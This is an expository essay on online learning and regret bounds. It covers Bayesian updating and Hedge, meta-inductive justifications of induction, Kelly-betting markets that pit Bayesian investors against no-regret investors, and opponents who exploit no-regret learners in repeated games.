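A Bayesian who is unsure which expert to believe gives each expert $i$ a prior probability $\pi_i$. After each outcome, she multiplies each expert's current probability by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then rescales the results to add to 1. When $\ell_t(i)$ is the log loss, the expert's probability for the outcome is $e^{-\ell_t(i)}$, so she is using Hedge with a learning rate of 1 and her priors as the starting weights. Sterkenburg (2020), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, works through this equivalence, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) introduces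 exponential weights as a generalization of the Bayesian method to other losses.

The Bayesian's regret bound is even easier to prove than Hedge's. If expert $i$ gave the whole sequence of outcomes the probability $P_i$, the Bayesian gave it $\sum_j\pi_jP_j$, which is at least $\pi_iP_i$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\text{her total log loss}\ \le\ \text{expert } i\text{'s total log loss}+\ln\frac1{\pi_i}.$$

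With equal priors on $N$ experts, the learner loses at most $\ln N$ more than the best expert on any sequence. For 10 experts that is about 2.3 in total, however many rounds are played. An expert with a prior of one in a thousand can beat her by at most about 6.9, so her guarantee is weakest against the experts she considers least plausible.

Unlike Hedge in the previous example, the Bayesian doesn't need a coin. She announces the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and the bound holds even if the adversary reads her forecast before choosing the outcome. Sterkenburg explains that similar methods achieve a constant bound on total regret for some other losses, including squared error, but not for the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For bounded convex losses in general, no method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. (A loss is convex if averaging two predictions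 never costs more than the average of their losses.)

### A hundred wrong guesses

A Bayesian can have low regret in log loss and still guess every outcome wrong. Suppose she guesses each toss of a coin, starting with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and an adversary chooses how it lands. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, her probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. She guesses the more likely side, or heads if there is a tie, and the adversary always picks the other side.

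| Toss | Her probability of heads | Her guess | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | heads |
| … | … | … | … |
| 99 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 100 | 50/101 | tails | heads |

After 100 tosses she has been wrong 100 times. The coin has landed heads 50 times, so always guessing heads or always guessing tails would have been wrong only 50 times. Her regret, measured in mistakes, is 50, and it grows by half a mistake per toss.

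Her log-loss regret remains small. Each possible bias is an expert, and each has a prior probability of zero, so the bound $\ln(1/\pi_i)$ is useless here. But the uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to $n$ equally likely, and every order of the same heads and tails equally likely too. She therefore gives a particular sequence with $k$ heads the probability

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nk}.$$

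A coin with a fixed bias $q$ gives that sequence the probability $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$. Multiplying this by $\binom nk$ gives the probability of getting $k$ heads in any order, which is at most 1. So no fixed bias gives the sequence more than $n+1$ times the probability that she gave it, and her regret is at most $\ln(n+1)$, or about 4.6 for 100 tosses. On the adversary's sequence, her regret is about 2.1.

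A different prior can lower the bound a little. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) derives a bound of $\ln(2\sqrt T)$, or 3.0 for 100 tosses, for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which in effect puts more prior weight on biases near 0 and 1. For continuous priors in general, *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) compares the learner with an average over many experts instead of a single one. Under a uniform prior, her regret against the average over experts whose biases lie in a band of width 0.1 is at most $\ln 10$.

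She is coherent and conditionalizes, so Lewis's bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss. She also expects to do well, since she gives 100 wrong guesses in a row a probability of about $10^{-31}$. Her trouble comes from turning probabilities into guesses. By the end, her probability of heads only moves between 0.500 and 0.495, which hardly affects her log loss but reverses her guess each time.

Guessing heads with a probability equal to her credence in heads would have protected her from this adversary, but against an ordinary coin that lands heads 70% of the time, she would soon be wrong on about 42% of tosses, whereas always guessing heads is wrong on 30%. Hedge does better in both cases. With "always heads" and "always tails" as the experts and a learning rate of about 0.24, her expected regret over 100 tosses is at most 5.9 mistakes. If the adversary keeps choosing the side she is less likely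 to guess, or tails if there is a tie, she makes about 53 mistakes on average instead of 100.

A coherent learner may have a strong regret bound for one loss function and none for another. If she must act on her forecasts, she needs a guarantee for the loss her actions incur.

### A prior over the adversary's future

Hedge with a learning rate of 0.24 looks like Bayes' rule with the evidence discounted. Another way to get a guarantee for actions is to keep the Bayesian form but change what the prior is about. Terenin and Negrea (2025) do this in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* by putting the prior on the rewards that the adversary will give each expert in future rounds.

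In each round, the learner adds up the rewards each expert has earned so far. She then samples future rewards from her prior, conditional on what she has seen, and adds them to the totals. She follows the expert with the highest total. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which means choosing each action with the probability that it is best.

Suppose there are two experts, and the prior treats every future reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/2. If one expert leads by 10 with 100 rounds to go, the learner follows it with probability about 84%, because the future rewards she imagines could easily erase the lead. With four rounds to go, she follows it almost certainly.

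Terenin and Negrea split her regret into two parts: the regret she would expect if her prior were true, and an excess that arises because the real adversary does not follow the prior. With normal priors of this kind and real rewards between −1 and 1, each part is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so the method matches the best possible rate for $N$ experts. They give the total as $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, but the two bounds in their derivation seem to add to at least $4\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which is the same rate with a larger constant.

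Their general bound on the excess requires the prior to treat rounds as independent, to give ties probability zero, and to be "equalizing": whatever has happened so far, every expert has the same expected reward in the next round. Under such a prior, past rewards give no information about future ones. A learner who really believed it would be indifferent between the experts in every round and would see no harm in always following the first one. Her beliefs therefore permit the choices that protect her but do not require them. The prior describes a very difficult opponent rather than what she believes, and the guarantee comes from how she randomizes over the prior's possible futures.

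The idea goes back to Gravin and colleagues (2016), who found that the optimal strategy in a game with three experts and discounted rewards has this form, with the optimal adversary as the prior. Terenin and Negrea also apply it to actions that can take any value between 0 and 1. If the rewards lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ and change with the action at a rate of at most $\lambda$, a suitable prior gives regret of order $\beta\sqrt{T\log(1+\lambda)}$. A smooth prior over reward functions is natural here because the learner could not keep a separate weight for every action.

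### Regret bounds and the problem of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that the past success of induction cannot justify relying on it in the future, because the argument would itself be inductive. Wesley Salmon added that someone who always predicts the opposite of past patterns could defend his method in the same way. Because the method has failed so far, he would use it to conclude that it should now succeed.

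*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) distinguishes object-induction from meta-induction. Object-induction projects observed patterns of events into the future, as when someone expects the sun to rise because it always has. Meta-induction compares the track records of prediction methods and relies on those that have done best.

1. Meta-induction is optimal, as a matter of mathematics. If it combines the predictions of $m$ methods with exponential weights and the loss is convex, its average loss after $n$ rounds exceeds that of the best method by at most $1.77\sqrt{(\ln m)/n}$, whatever happens. For ten methods this is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000.
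2. As a matter of experience, object-inductive methods have had the best records so far. Meta-induction therefore recommends them, and anyone justified in following meta-induction is justified in following them too.

Hans Reichenbach tried to show that object-induction is optimal, arguing that if it fails, every other method must fail too. Critics objected that a clairvoyant might perfectly predict a world without regularities. Schurz can accept this, since a meta-inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's record and copy her. He does not claim that meta-induction is reliable, because in some worlds every available method fails.

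Schurz lets the meta-inductivist predict a weighted average, so she doesn't need to randomize. When predictions must be yes or no, he prefers a group of meta-inductivists whose average prediction comes close to the weighted average. Sterkenburg reports that Schurz avoids randomizing because it protects the learner only if events are independent of the choice she draws, which he did not want to assume.

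Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that for any two induction algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many priors under which the first does better as priors under which the second does. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. The two results are compatible. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, all methods, including meta-induction, do equally badly on average. But following the current leader can do much worse than the best method on some sequences. Meta-induction avoids such large losses, though it does slightly worse than following the leader on other sequences.

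### Justified for now

Sterkenburg accepts most of the first step but finds that the second needs a stronger premise than Schurz gives it. The method with the largest weight need not determine the prediction. Suppose science leads each of 1,000 rivals by 3 in total log loss. A Bayesian with equal priors gives each rival a twentieth of the weight of science, but the rivals together hold 98% of the total weight. Science would need to lead each rival by about 11.5 to hold 99% of the weight. Science may well have such a lead over horoscopes, but this is a strong empirical claim.

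His second objection is that the argument justifies following science only for now, not in general. If science began to fail and a rival began to succeed, meta-induction would eventually switch to the rival.

Schurz finds two objections in this. If "for now" means "given the present evidence", he accepts it, since scientific theories are also justified only until new evidence overturns them. If it means that the argument covers only the next event, he agrees that the standard prediction game leaves a gap, and he extends the game to distant events. His methods may "predict" past events, such as ice ages, as long as nobody used those events to design the methods. He then looks for exchangeability, meaning that the predicted probabilities depend on how often each outcome has occurred but not on the order. He thinks a rational person should believe in exchangeability if it holds approximately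 across many varied games, and if the methods compared include both simple inductive rules and rules that would do better if the frequencies were drifting.

This is a reasonable account of how scientists come to trust a stable frequency. Schurz concedes that it covers only periods over which people can test predictions, and that a law meant to hold forever needs support from inference to the best explanation. The account also doesn't predict when a stable pattern will end, and a learner can satisfy a regret bound while failing for a very long time after a change. Suppose science is right for 10,000 rounds and then wrong for 5,000, while a rival is wrong in half of the first 10,000 rounds and right ever after. Each makes 5,000 mistakes. A learner who uses Hedge to combine them also makes about 5,000, nearly all after the change, and has almost no regret.

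She could protect herself by adding, for each round, an expert that follows science until that round and the rival from then on. She would then have about 15,000 experts, one of which never makes a mistake, and Hedge's simple bound would limit her to about 760 expected mistakes. The value of a regret guarantee therefore depends heavily on which methods the learner thought to include.

### A pool that keeps growing

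People keep inventing prediction methods, and a guarantee for a fixed list does not cover methods added later. Sterkenburg's *The Metainductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019) argues that Schurz therefore needs a form of optimality that holds for an expanding pool. Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending his theorem to pools that grow without limit but more slowly than exponentially.

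The bound for a fixed pool depends on $(\ln m)/n$, which suggests why the pool's rate of growth matters. If there are $n^2$ methods after $n$ rounds, this ratio still tends to zero. If the number of methods doubles every round, the ratio stays at $\ln 2$ and the bound never becomes useful. A pool containing every possible pattern of predictions for a series of coin tosses would grow this fast, because there are $2^n$ ways to predict $n$ tosses.

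*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) derives its bounds from the standard one for unequal priors. Under log loss, for example, a Bayesian could reserve a prior of $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$th expert on an infinite list. These priors add up to 1, and her regret against the millionth expert is at most 27.6. This works well for a growing list, but the learner cannot promise to match what a method would have achieved before anyone proposed it, because it made no predictions then.

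### Which methods count as induction

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, accepts the first step of Schurz's argument but disputes the second. Showing that object-induction has the best record requires a way to distinguish it from other methods. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using John Norton's material theory of induction, on which a good inductive inference rests on facts about its own subject rather than on a universal rule. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction disagree about particular cases. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory, her inference was good immediately because a known principle about crystals supported it, whereas meta-induction would have required a track record first.

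Sterkenburg avoided the problem of identification by treating the whole of scientific method as one strategy, competing with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. This seems good enough for someone choosing between science and astrology, but it doesn't help a scientist choose between two ways of extrapolating the same data.

Bakshi's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on what object-induction is. Some methods, which he names after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, have so far made exactly the same predictions as object-induction but will differ from it at some later date. Since their records are identical, meta-induction gives no reason to prefer object-induction. Bakshi concludes that the argument cannot justify object-induction even for now.

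That conclusion depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the pool contains object-induction and 99 Goodman methods, all with equal weight. If the Goodman methods all have different departure dates and the first departs tomorrow, 99% of the weight still supports object-induction's prediction for tomorrow. If all 99 depart tomorrow and make the same prediction, only 1% supports object-induction's, even though the data so far are the same.

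Schurz would exclude Goodman methods from the pool because they are more complex, meaning that the shortest programs describing them are longer. Bakshi objects that this amounts to giving them zero weight and so assumes that none of them will turn out to be right, which is the kind of inductive assumption the argument was supposed to avoid. Excluding them is also risky, because the experts that protected the learner when science began to fail were Goodman methods too.

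A small positive weight would be better than none. A method with a prior of one in a million can beat a Bayesian by at most 13.8 in total log loss, so she would eventually follow it if it kept succeeding. But until then her predictions would depend on her preference for simple methods. The regret bound holds for every choice of prior, so it cannot justify that preference.

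## Bayesian and no-regret investors in one market

In a market, the choice of prior can matter a great deal even when a regret bound holds for every prior. Two investors who both predict almost as well as possible can end up with very different shares of the wealth, because small differences in accuracy compound.

### A market with one asset per state

Suppose it rains each day with probability 0.7, independently of other days. A market trades two assets, one that pays out if it rains tomorrow and one that pays out if it stays dry. Every day each investor divides all her wealth between the two. Those who bought the asset that pays out share all the money invested that day, in proportion to what they spent on that asset.

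Ann and Bob start with £50 each. Ann puts 70% of her money on rain and Bob puts 60%, so £65 of the £100 is on rain. If it rains, Ann receives 35/65 of the pot, or £53.85, and Bob receives £46.15. If it stays dry, Ann gets £42.86 and Bob £57.14.

With any number of states and investors, let $\alpha^n_t(s)$ be the fraction of her wealth that investor $n$ puts on state $s$ in round $t$, and let $w^n_t$ be her share of all wealth. The price of the asset for state $s$ is the total spent on it, $p_t(s)=\sum_n\alpha^n_t(s)\,w^n_t$. If $s$ occurs, her wealth changes by the factor $\alpha^n_t(s)/p_t(s)$. Everyone faces the same price, so it cancels when we compare two investors. Rain multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.7/0.6, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.4. If $s_t$ is the state that occurs in round $t$, then after $T$ rounds

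$$\ln\frac{w^n_T}{w^m_T}=\ln\frac{w^n_0}{w^m_0}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln\alpha^n_t(s_t)-\ln\alpha^m_t(s_t)\big].$$

The logarithms are minus the two investors' log losses, with fractions of wealth in place of probabilities. Measuring both totals against the best fixed division of wealth in hindsight turns them into regrets:

$$\ln\frac{w^n_T}{w^m_T}=\ln\frac{w^n_0}{w^m_0}+R^m_T-R^n_T.$$

An investor therefore survives, meaning she keeps some minimum share of the wealth forever, only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. If the gap to even one competitor grows without limit, her share tends to zero. Survival is a much stricter condition than no-regret, which only requires average regret to vanish. If one investor's regret after $T$ rounds is $\ln T$ and another's is $2\ln T$, both are no-regret, but after a million rounds the second has a millionth of the first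 one's wealth.

An investor who puts nothing on a state loses everything the first time that state occurs. Hedge would soon go bankrupt in this market if it picked a single asset at random each day, so a learner has to spread its money across the assets.

An investor who uses Kelly betting maximizes the expected growth rate of her wealth by betting a fraction of it on each state equal to her probability for that state, whatever the prices. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when investors bet this way, wealth moves between them exactly as a Bayesian would move probability between experts. The investors' shares of wealth act as prior probabilities, and the price is the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts.

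### A Bayesian with the true model on her list

Ann considers three models, on which the daily chance of rain is 60%, 70% or 80%, and gives them equal prior probabilities. Her wealth always equals the average of what she would have had by betting on each model alone from the start. If the true chance is 70%, she therefore always has at least a third as much as someone who began with the same money and knew this. With two states, even that person has an expected regret of about 0.5, because the best division in hindsight fits the random fluctuations in the weather. Ann's expected regret is at most about 0.5 + ln 3 = 1.6, however long she plays.

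Carol starts with a uniform prior over the long-run frequency of rain, as the coin guesser did over the coin's bias. She therefore has the same regret bound of $\ln(n+1)$ after $n$ days, which makes her a no-regret learner. When the chance of rain is fixed, her regret typically grows like half the logarithm of $n$. Bob also updates by Bayes' rule, but he considers only two possible chances of rain, 60% and 80%.

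For each £1 held by someone who started with the same wealth and knew the true chance, they have the following amounts if it has rained on exactly 70% of days:

| Days | Ann (60%, 70%, 80%) | Bob (60%, 80%) | Carol (every frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £0.85 | £0.78 | £0.34 |
| 100 | £0.39 | £0.09 | £0.11 |
| 1,000 | £0.33 | £2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | £0.04 |
| 10,000 | £0.33 | £8 × 10⁻⁹⁵ | £0.01 |

After 10,000 days Carol's total regret is about 4.5, or less than 0.0005 per day, which would be excellent by most standards. But Ann has 29 times Carol's wealth by then, and about 290 times after a million days. Any learner whose regret grows logarithmically falls behind Ann in the same way, because Ann's regret does not grow.

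Bayes' rule is itself a no-regret algorithm for log loss, and Carol uses it too, so this result does not show that Bayes' rule beats no-regret learning. Carol falls behind because she gives weight to more possibilities than Ann does. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, had already found this pattern in complete markets, where investors can bet on every state separately. Other things being equal, such markets favour Bayesians who do not rule out the truth, and among those, the ones with smaller parameter spaces. One of those other things is patience, since an investor who consumes more of her wealth each year can disappear despite having accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley also showed that this kind of selection can fail in incomplete markets.

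Simulation results are consistent with the theory. In one simulation, the true distribution was (0.7, 0.3), and two learners were given the models (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). One learner was Bayesian. The other used UCB (upper confidence bound), a no-regret method that follows one model at a time and favours models with good records or few trials. The Bayesian drove the UCB learner out of the market.

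Another simulation matched two Bayesians who started with equal wealth and gave equal prior weight to each model on their lists. One had the three models above, and the other had those three plus (0.5, 0.5). The longer list puts less initial weight on the true model, which would permanently leave that investor with three quarters of the other's wealth. When two UCB learners had lists of different lengths, the one with the shorter list was ahead only in the early learning phase, and they did about equally well in the long run.

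### A Bayesian without the true model

Bob's fate in the table shows how much Ann's success depends on her list. The expected daily loss in log wealth from betting $\alpha$ when the true distribution is $q$ is the relative entropy

$$I_q(\alpha)=\sum_s q_s\ln\frac{q_s}{\alpha_s}.$$

For Bob's two models this gives

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx0.0216,\qquad 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}\approx0.0282.$$

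His beliefs converge to the model with the smaller relative entropy, so he ends up certain that the chance of rain is 60%. From then on his regret grows by about 0.0216 per day. A no-regret learner's average regret tends to zero, so every such learner eventually drives him out of the market. In the table, Carol overtakes him after about 85 days. She only has to bet on her own beliefs, whereas the bookmaker in Catonini and Lanzani's work on misspecified learners designed bets to exploit the learner's mistake.

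If the error is small, though, overtaking may take a long time. Suppose Bob always bets 69% on rain. He then loses only about 0.000235 per day to someone who knows the truth. If everyone starts with the same wealth, Ann overtakes him after about 4,700 days and Carol after about 20,000. A learner with a regret of $\sqrt T$ would need about 18 million days, or 50,000 years. In general, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability leads to a loss of at least $2\varepsilon^2$ per round, so the time to overtake is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a competitor with constant regret and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for one with a regret of $\sqrt T$. In a simulation of a million rounds, a slightly misspecified Bayesian could hold a significant share of the market for a while before a regret minimizer took over.

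A list of models can also fail because the world changes. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two models, a 75% and a 25% chance of rain, and the true chance is 75% for 2,000 days and 25% thereafter. By the time of the change she is so sure of the first model that she typically needs another 2,000 days to become undecided again. She can shorten this delay by adding $1/t^2$ to the weight of every model after her update on day $t$, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The additions shrink fast enough that they add only a constant amount to her regret if nothing changes. But on day 2,000 the 25% model still has a weight of at least about one in four million, so she recovers in about 28 days. This protects her against a switch between models on her list, but it doesn't help Bob, whose list never contained the true model.

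### Errors in updating

A Bayesian can have the true model on her list and still fail if she applies Bayes' rule imprecisely. Suppose she compares the true model with one false one. Bayes' rule adds each day's evidence to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities. A learner with a trembling hand flips a coin each day. On heads, she multiplies the new evidence by 1.1 and the old log-odds by 0.9 before adding them. On tails, she swaps the two weights, so each weight averages 1, its correct value.

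Errors in opposite directions don't cancel when they multiply. One error of each kind multiplies the old log-odds by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. In a typical run, evidence about 900 days old keeps only 1% of its weight. The learner therefore judges mostly by recent weather, and her probability for the false model keeps fluctuating instead of going to zero. Her average daily loss never vanishes, so any learner who converges to the truth, however slowly, drives her out of the market.

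This holds for errors of any size, but the damage from very small errors is probably negligible over any realistic investment horizon. With errors of 1% instead of 10%, evidence takes about 92,000 days to lose 99% of its weight, and in that time she would normally gather enough evidence to be almost certain of the true model.

The kind of error she makes also matters. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, proved that an investor who consistently under-reacts to evidence never loses all his wealth to a Bayesian with the same information, on any sequence of outcomes. When the Bayesian learns the truth, the under-reacting investor learns it at a comparable rate. If their common list of models omits the truth, the under-reacting investor may drive the Bayesian out of the market, provided that he under-reacts strongly enough and some mixture of the models is more accurate than any single one. Bob's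 list meets the second condition, since the average of 60% and 80% is the true 70%. Bob converges to 60%, whereas an investor who is slower to give up on either model can keep betting close to 70%.

If the true chance were 50%, a mixture of 60% and 80% would be less accurate than 60% alone, so Massari's result does not show that under-reaction helps with every bad list. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compared four learning processes in two cases of misspecification and found it generally difficult to rank them by long-run performance.

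### Hedging against one's own model

An investor can combine the two approaches by starting as a Bayesian and running a no-regret algorithm in the background. If her Bayesian bets fall too far behind what the algorithm would have earned, she switches to the algorithm permanently. The shortfall that triggers the switch grows roughly like $\sqrt{t\ln t}$ after $t$ rounds. This threshold is high enough that, if her list contains the truth, the probability that she switches by mistake within $T$ rounds is at most $1/T$. Her expected regret stays constant if the list contains the truth and grows only a little faster than $\sqrt T$ if it doesn't.

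This is an attractive regret guarantee, but it doesn't ensure survival. Suppose Bob follows the switching rule with a horizon of a million days, and everyone must put at least 20% on each asset. He would switch after about 450,000 days, when Carol's wealth would exceed his by a factor with more than 4,000 digits. Switching stops the loss from growing linearly, but it doesn't recover the wealth he has already lost.

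Bob might do better to defer to the market from the start. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that fractional Kelly betting, in which an investor stakes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the usual amount, is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a mixture of the investor's own probability, with weight $\lambda$, and the market price. If Carol's wealth has brought the price close to 0.70 and Bob gives his own 60% a weight of 0.2, he bets as if the chance of rain were 68%. His daily loss falls from 0.0216 to about 0.0009. He still loses his wealth in the long run, but more than twenty times as slowly.

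### If someone chose the weather

In all the comparisons between Ann, Bob and Carol, the weather is random and nobody plans bets around another investor's update rule. These comparisons measure how robust each investor is to their own mistakes, and Ann would lose her advantage over Carol if an adversary controlled the weather. The equation that links wealth to regret holds on every sequence, so it still applies in that case. If the adversary made every day dry, Ann would never put more than 40% of her wealth on the right asset, and after 100 days Carol would have more than 10³⁷ times Ann's wealth. Carol's bound guarantees that after $n$ days she has at least $1/(n+1)$ of the wealth of any investor who started with the same amount and kept to one fixed division.

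Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that in a market of Kelly bettors, the price satisfies the Bayesian's log-loss bound, with each investor's initial share of the wealth in place of an expert's prior. This holds even if an adversary chooses both the outcomes and the investors' forecasts. The bound is useful to people who use the price as a forecast, but it does not limit how much any investor loses.

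## A repeated game against an opponent who plans around the learner's rule

In a repeated game, an opponent who knows the learner's rule can choose each move partly for its effect on what she will do later. No investor in the market chose bets to exploit how another would update. Unlike the rainmaker, who only wanted to ruin a forecaster's record, this opponent has his own payoffs, which need not be the opposite of hers, and he wants to steer her towards the actions that give him the highest payoffs.

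### What commitment is worth

Suppose a railway decides each day whether to check tickets, and a commuter decides whether to buy one. A check costs the railway £1. If the commuter rides without a ticket and nobody checks, he saves the £4 fare and the railway loses it. If the railway catches him, it recovers the fare, and he ends up £12 worse off than if he had bought a ticket.

If the railway announces that it will check at random on slightly more than a quarter of days, the commuter does best to buy a ticket every day. With checks on exactly a quarter of days, riding free would break even, saving him £4 on three days out of four and costing him £12 on the fourth. The railway then pays about £0.25 a day for the checks and loses nothing else.

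Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader commits to a strategy, which may be randomized, and a follower plays the best response to it. The Stackelberg value is the leader's average payoff from the best possible commitment, which is −£0.25 here.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can get almost as much from any no-regret learner without announcing a strategy as he could by publicly committing to the best one. In every round he plays the strategy he would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the response he wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Each time she responds differently, her expected regret grows by at least a fixed amount, so she can do so in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. The proof assumes that she has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of her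 other actions matches or beats whatever he does.

A well-informed opponent will therefore get at least roughly the Stackelberg value. Whether he can get more depends on which no-regret rule the learner uses.

### Up for a thousand rounds, then Down

Many standard rules favour the action with the best record so far. Deng and colleagues call a rule mean-based if, in a game of $T$ rounds, it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, where $\gamma$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. An action's total includes what it would have earned in rounds when the learner played something else. Hedge is mean-based at the usual learning rates.

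Deng and colleagues built a game in which such a learner greatly benefits the opponent. He chooses Up or Down, and she chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell lists her payoff first, then his.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent wants the learner to play Right while he plays Down, but she would play Mid if she expected Down. Suppose he commits to playing Up with probability $p$ and Down otherwise. If $p$ is below 1/2, she plays Mid and he gets −2. If $p$ is between 1/2 and 10/11, she plays Right and he gets $2-4p$, which is at most 0. If $p$ is above 10/11, she plays Left and he gets 0. The most he can get by committing, his Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

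They now play 2,000 rounds. For simplicity, the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. The opponent plays Up 1,000 times and then Down 1,000 times.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals afterwards for Left, Mid, Right | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Up | Left | 100, −1,000, 0 | 0 |
| 1,001–1,100 | Down | Left | 0, −900, 0 | 0 |
| 1,101–2,000 | Down | Right | −900, 0, 0 | 1,800 |

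He earns nothing in the first thousand rounds, but they give Mid such a bad record that she avoids it for the rest of the game, even though it would now give her 1 in every round. He collects 1,800 in total, or 0.9 per round.

She gains 100 in the first stage and loses 100 in the second, so her total payoff is 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −900. Her external regret, which compares her payoff with that of the best fixed action, is therefore zero.

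The same plan works against Hedge, which, unlike always following the leader, is a no-regret rule. If Hedge multiplies an action's weight by $e^{0.1}$ for each unit of payoff, the opponent expects to gain about 1,630 and the learner's external regret is about 5. A slower rate helps her in a short game. The rate that minimizes the simple regret bound for 2,000 rounds, about 0.012, cuts his gain to about 760, because she often plays Right by chance while he is still playing Up. Over a million rounds, with the rate tuned to that length, the plan gains him about 0.87 per round.

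The opponent fixes his plan in advance, so he doesn't have to watch the learner's moves during the game, and Deng and colleagues stress that the same plan works against every mean-based rule. He does need to know her payoffs, because he steers her by changing the payoff totals of her three actions. Finding the best plan for an arbitrary game is harder. Deng and colleagues turned it into a problem of steering a point through a space with one coordinate for each of the learner's actions, and they left open how to solve it.

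### A buyer who remembers the free samples

Braverman, Mao and colleagues had found the same weakness in auctions a year earlier, in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. As Hartline summarizes their result, a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full surplus, meaning everything the goods are worth to the buyer. This is more than the monopoly revenue, which is the most any fixed way of selling would earn and also the Stackelberg value of this game. The seller attracts the buyer with low prices, then raises them once his past purchases have paid off well.

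For example, suppose an item is worth £1 to the buyer in 60% of rounds and £2 in the other 40%, and only he knows its value in each round. As in an auction, he must decide whether to take part before he learns what he will pay. He keeps a separate record for each value and buys as long as buying at that value has paid off so far.

At a fixed price of £1, the seller earns £1 per round. At £2 she earns £0.80, because the buyer pays that price in only 40% of rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, a fixed price therefore earns her at most £2,000. Instead, she gives the item away for 1,600 rounds and charges £10 in the last 400.

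| | Item worth £1 | Item worth £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free items | 960 | 640 |
| Buyer's gain from them | £960 | £1,280 |
| Purchases at £10 | 107 | 160 |
| Buyer's loss on those | £963 | £1,280 |
| Seller's revenue | £1,070 | £1,600 |

The seller takes £2,670 in total, about £1.34 per round, while the average item is worth £1.40. The buyer loses £3 over the whole game. Never buying would have left him at zero, so his external regret is only £3.

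A rule against paying more than the item is worth would stop this particular scheme. But a guarantee of low external regret doesn't require such a rule, because it allows early gains to offset later losses.

### Regret for each action separately

Swap regret detects what external regret misses in the game with Up and Down. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, chosen separately for each action. Let $b_t$ be her action in round $t$, $a_t$ the opponent's, and $u$ her payoff. Her swap regret is

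$$\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(b_t),a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $f$ assigns a replacement to each action. External regret allows only replacements that turn every action into the same one.

No other action would have earned her more in total over the 1,100 rounds she played Left. In the 900 rounds she played Right, the opponent always played Down, and Mid would have earned her 900. Her swap regret is therefore 900, or 0.45 per round.

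Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent cannot earn noticeably more than his Stackelberg value from a learner whose average swap regret vanishes. Hartline gives a shorter proof.

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action $b$, record how often the opponent played each of his moves in those rounds, and the average amount $\rho_b$ by which the best replacement would have beaten $b$.
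2. If $\rho_b$ is zero, $b$ was a best response to that mixture of moves. The opponent could have committed to the mixture and got the same response, so in those rounds he averaged at most his Stackelberg value $V$.
3. If $\rho_b$ is positive, $b$ was only within $\rho_b$ of a best response. The most he can earn under this weaker condition is the solution of a linear program, and it exceeds $V$ by at most $C\rho_b$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.
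4. Averaging over all rounds gives him at most $V+Cr$, where $r$ is her average swap regret.

In Deng and colleagues' game, $C$ is 2. Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if the opponent plays Up at least a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the time, and his average payoff is then at most $2\rho$. The learner's average swap regret was 0.45, so the opponent could average at most 0.9 per round, and he received exactly that amount.

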